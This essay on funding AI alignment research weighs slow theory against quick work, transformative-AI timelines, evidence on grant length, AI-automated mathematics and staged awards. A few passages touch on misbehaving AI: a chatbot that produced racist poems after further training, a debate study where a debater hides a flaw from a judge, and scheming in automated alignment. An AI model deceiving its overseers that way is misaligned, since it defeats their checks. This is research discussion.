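Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, makes the most detailed case for theory. In 2026 he left to co-found Resolution, a nonprofit that studies how to align superintelligent AI, and several members of AISI's alignment team joined him. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI companies do hardly any theory because experiments have worked so well for so long that the companies find it hard to commit to anything else. If he is right, his point supports AISI's decision to fund neglected subjects.

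Irving also doubts that experiments on today's models show how models with much greater abilities will behave. A Go program that trains against one weak opponent learns moves that beat only that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. People who rate a superhuman AI's answers could be like that weak opponent. He saw a milder problem at Google DeepMind in about 2022, when his team trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. After they taught it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems on request. Mathematics can at least describe systems that nobody has built yet, such as AIs that debate for hundreds of turns, whereas current models lose accuracy after a few.

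But experiments can also find problems that last. Researchers at OpenAI had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers, and found that a debater could hide a flaw in a long argument. Beth Barnes, who led the work, quickly found and fixed several other weaknesses but got stuck on this one, which AISI's theorists are still trying to fix. The length of a project is therefore a poor guide to how long its findings will matter.

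Slow research needs a patient funder, which is a common reason for asking governments to pay for basic science. A state has no shareholders and will probably still exist in 2040. But after DSIT's abolition and NSF's terminations, a foundation may be more patient than the British or American government.

There may also be plenty of time. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, puts his median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, and gives a one-in-five chance that such AI arrives first. The risk of being late therefore costs the book only a fifth of its expected value. If *P* is the chance that a slow project pays off too late, and a quick one is certain to be in time, the slow project has to be at least

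*1 / (1 − P)*

times as valuable to be the better choice. For Ord's five-year project, that is 1.25 times. He also quotes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo that gave a 63% chance of AI as good as top experts by January 2033. On that forecast, a project that pays off in January 2033 has to be 2.7 times as valuable as a quick one.

Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it about half the time. But he is mainly addressing people who already work on AI risk, who he thinks may give too much weight to early dates for transformative AI. In an interview summarized by its host, Robert Wiblin, Ord says that governments still give too little weight to transformative AI arriving soon, although he rejects blanket advice to work only on quick projects. His argument supports governments funding a mixture of quick and slow research, with a good deal of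 quick work.

### The case for quick research

Irving wants theoretical research done quickly because he thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years. Resolution warns in its launch post that if separate groups share ideas only every six months, they will get very few exchanges before then. On that view, a four-year grant is badly timed, whether it funds theory or other research.

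A result that arrives late could still matter if governments slow AI down. Irving suggests a pause of at least a few months when a company is about to train a very dangerous model. The company could then use safety methods that make training 2 to 10 times slower, which it would be unlikely to accept during a race. So developers might ignore a method in 2027 and need it in 2029. But researchers would have to develop it before the pause, because a few months is not long enough to start from nothing.

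Academic research topics also become outdated as models change, and *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, a forum essay, points out that institutions move much more slowly than AI progress. The essay partly answers this concern by arguing that methods that help only up to a known breaking point are still valuable, especially if researchers understand why they break there. A funder could ask applicants to look for that point rather than predict which models will exist in two years.

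Quick research could also produce tools for inspectors. If governments sign the agreement on independent verification that Burnham wants in 2027, inspectors will have to check companies' claims with whatever tools exist by then. Companies have little reason to build tools that help outsiders expose their false claims, so governments can't assume that companies will pay for all the near-term research. This weakens the main argument for governments to specialize in slow work.

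### What people and institutions are worth

A grant program that never produces a useful theorem might still train people who understand the subject. If timelines are long, this could be its largest benefit. Ord recalls that when Allan Dafoe told him ten years ago about a new field called AI governance, he didn't know what Dafoe was talking about. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to hire them. Because members of a field train others, starting one early can lead to many more practitioners later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* similarly argues that outreach to high school students is most valuable if transformative AI is a long way off.

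If timelines are short, training beginners is worth much less, because a student who starts a four-year PhD in fall 2027 will finish in 2031. An experienced complexity theorist who changes subject might contribute within months, so AISI's effort to recruit from other disciplines makes sense even under fairly early forecasts. The case for CIFAR's spending on students and trainees depends more on timelines being long.

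Public expertise is useful in both cases. Irving says governments sometimes listen only to other governments. When AISI presented its own research together with work by groups like METR, foreign officials paid more attention than they would have to those groups alone. He thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or nonprofits, because the companies already have so many. AISI particularly needs senior people, since it finds talented junior ones much easier to hire.

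Governments can't always keep the people they train. Irving left AISI for family reasons, but Resolution also pays well above academic and nonprofit salaries, and few civil services could match it. The departures may have contributed to AISI's failure to open a second round, though the people who left still work on alignment.

Resolution wants to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and does not plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring. It admits that its plan could leave these researchers with fewer opportunities, because it will compete for the experienced people who might otherwise have started organizations and hired them. It would like somebody to create postdoc-like positions for young researchers with their own ideas. Public grants are a natural way to fund these positions, since universities already supervise beginners, but the grants would have to last long enough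 for a beginner to take the job.

### Whether longer grants change what researchers do

Both sides assume that a longer grant leads people to choose different research. The best-known evidence comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit, with others who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. HHMI chooses people instead of projects, usually for five years, and its first review is lenient. Anybody it drops gets two more years of funding to wind down. The usual NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specified project and is hard to renew after a failure.

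The study compares 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. Azoulay and colleagues removed people with no good match, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners, and weighted the prize winners to resemble the HHMI group. They estimated that an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and nearly doubled the number in the most-cited 1%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as one would expect of people who take more risks.

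It is unclear how much of this came from the longer awards. HHMI also gave its scientists more money, more freedom and better feedback, and it didn't choose them at random. HHMI scientists published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The blog Nintil calls the size of the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and questions whether the model would work beyond a small elite.

For alignment, the timing of the gain matters at least as much as its size. The two groups produced similar work for about three years after the appointments, and their output began to diverge only after four or five. On the same schedule, HHMI-style awards that started in August 2027 would not outperform ordinary grants until 2031 or 2032. The gain might come sooner in alignment because many of its experiments take less time than breeding mice, but nobody has measured this.

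In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) isolated the effect of grant length by asking professors about imaginary grants. They emailed 131,672 researchers at about 150 American universities and used answers from 4,175 professors. Each professor considered a grant with a random amount between $100,000 and $2 million and a random length between 2 and 10 years. They then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would allow.

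The effects were small. Doubling a grant's length made professors about 4 percentage points less likely to choose to work faster, an option 36% chose overall. On average, it had no clear effect on whether they chose riskier projects. Tenured professors did take more risks when grants were longer, and the effect of doubling the length was about 7 points larger for them than for professors without tenure. Myers and Tham suggest that people whose jobs come up for review soon can't risk a slow project, however long the grant.

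In another experiment, each professor compared a short grant with a longer one and said how large the longer one would have to be to seem equally good. From the answers, Myers and Tham estimated how people trade money against time. If a grant of *A₁* lasts *D₁* years, an equally attractive grant that lasts *D₂* years is worth

*A₂ = A₁ × (D₁ / D₂)^0.30*

By this formula, researchers would find £405,000 over four years about as attractive as £500,000 over two, so they would give up only about a fifth of the money to double the time.

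These results may not apply to the shortest alignment grants. The survey's shortest grant lasted two years, and the difference between 6 months and 24 probably matters much more, because it determines whether a team can hire anybody. The survey also left out nonprofits, which have no tenure. Still, Myers and Tham's main conclusion that grant design influences who applies more than what the winners do probably carries over. A six-month alignment grant will mostly attract people who already have a team.

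Job security alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce better work. *Tenure and research trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 12,000 American academics and found that after getting tenure they did more novel and risky research but wrote fewer highly cited papers. HHMI combined security with a real chance of losing it. It dropped 15.5% of its scientists at the first review and 28% of those who reached the second, when it paid much closer attention to their achievements.

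### When AI does the research

All these studies describe research done before AI could do much of it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The results extended to theoretical computer science and included a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly in signal processing. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that in November an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis.

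A proof that a team planned to spend a year on could now take hours. OpenAI's model got results on roughly 9% of the 4,000 or so problems it was given. At that rate, it would get results on about one of AISI's ten open problems on debate. The rate could be higher, because fewer people have tried to solve these problems than famous ones, or lower, because some of them are less precisely stated. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost $1,000 to $11,000, including the failed attempts. A year's salary for the postdoc at King's College London would pay for at least five results.

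Irving expects AI to speed up theory more than experiments, because a computer can check a proof. But proving the theorem is only part of a project. Suppose a team needs 6 months to define its problem, 12 to prove a theorem and 6 to test it on real models. If AI cuts the proof to a week, the project still takes about a year. If the funding takes 7 months to award and the result takes 12 months to put to use, the payoff horizon falls from 43 months to about 31. The funder would then account for 22% of the delay instead of 16%.

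Public money would also have to buy different things, including good problem statements. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Bloom built a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and had to work out the most sensible version of those that Erdős had stated unclearly. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, the status of 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, though people had solved some of them years earlier. Schmidt Sciences, one of the Alignment Project's partners, paid for a similar collection, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* open problems. A list of alignment problems precise enough for an AI to attempt would cost little, and anyone could use it.

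Checking results will cost more. Of OpenAI's results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Mathematicians have to read the rest, and by October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Even when Lean verifies a proof, a person has to confirm that the formal statement means what the researchers intended. In alignment, someone also has to judge whether a result's assumptions match how companies train models.

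Researchers would also need access to the best models. Resolution expects companies to keep some of these from the public for long periods and to share them only with organizations that have strong security. Few university departments have such security. AISI could negotiate access for its grantees or let them work on its own systems, which would probably help them more than extra months of salary. The grantees would also need a larger computing budget than CIFAR allows in its second Catalyst round.

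There are several reasons to doubt that this will make alignment theory fast:

- Somebody has to choose what to prove. Resolution suggests that good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says that models don't yet have the judgment of the best human researchers. An AI can't prove that a system is honest until somebody has defined honesty.
- People have to understand the results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but expected some to become useful if mathematicians understood the ideas in them. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that preprint submissions have doubled in some areas within a year, but that the value of the extra work is hard to measure.
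- Mistakes in research that depends on judgment can be very hard to catch. Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AIs aren't scheming, and refers readers to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) for the details. A mistake in a safety argument could persuade a company to release a dangerous model.

If theory becomes cheap, companies can fund it as easily as governments can, and the argument that companies neglect it will be somewhat weaker. For now, a two-year grant to prove a clearly stated theorem seems like a poor use of money. A government would probably do better to pay people to decide which theorems matter and test whether they apply to real models.

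### Redesigning the awards

Staged awards release more money after a review. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) emphasizes how well staged awards encourage productive use of grants, but adds that economists have done little work on how the stages affect one another. A team facing an early review may choose safe work. Resolution's $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving mostly avoids this problem. Resolution is guaranteed $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. A funder can check both without requiring early research results. A government could give postdocs some reason to join by offering one year of funding plus two more on similar terms, deciding on the extension three months before the first year ends, and paying for a wind-down if it says no.

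Rules for changing a project matter more now that an AI might settle a team's question in the second month of its grant. Azoulay and colleagues describe how Mario Capecchi applied to NIH in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, on gene targeting in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, had strong evidence within four years, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. He would have had trouble doing this under AISI's monthly milestones. A better rule would let a team change its question or move money from salaries to computing after telling the funder, which would have two weeks to object. The public would still have a record of where the money went.

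Standing open calls shorten the wait to submit a proposal. Replacing an annual call with quarterly deadlines would reduce the average wait from six months to six weeks. Reviewers could still compare a batch of proposals, which they can't do when they judge each one as it arrives. But they would have to meet four times a year, and AISI's experts have other work. Governments probably can't move as fast as Coefficient Giving, which confirmed its grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. Coefficient Giving was dealing with a single applicant, while a public agency normally has to run a competition.

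A reserve lets a program fund good proposals it has already reviewed. While AISI was choosing the first Alignment Project awards, Irving wrote that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. When OpenAI contributed, its money went to projects that had already been vetted, without a new call or selection process. AISI funded 60 projects, so there may be about 40 more it could support in the same way, though applicants would need to update their proposals, which are now more than a year old. A reserve could also pay for larger experiments as soon as a project produces an unexpectedly good result. The UK's annual budgets make it hard for a department to hold money back, but a philanthropic partner could.

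Governments could test these designs before adopting them widely. IFP, an American think tank, wants research agencies to have units that can order such trials, and points to the UK's Metascience Unit, which has already studied partly random selection of grants. Alignment programs are too small to test award length alone. In Myers and Tham's survey, a realistic change in grant design moved researchers' choices by only 1 or 2 percentage points. To detect a 2-point difference reliably, a funder would need about 10,000 grants of each length. A fund with 60 projects, half short and half long, could detect only differences of about 37 points or more. A trial would therefore have to cover many fields and funders, and even then it might detect only large effects. The Sloan Foundation (2026) has given Myers $391,680 to study the broader question of how to allocate money and credit in science as researchers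 use more AI.
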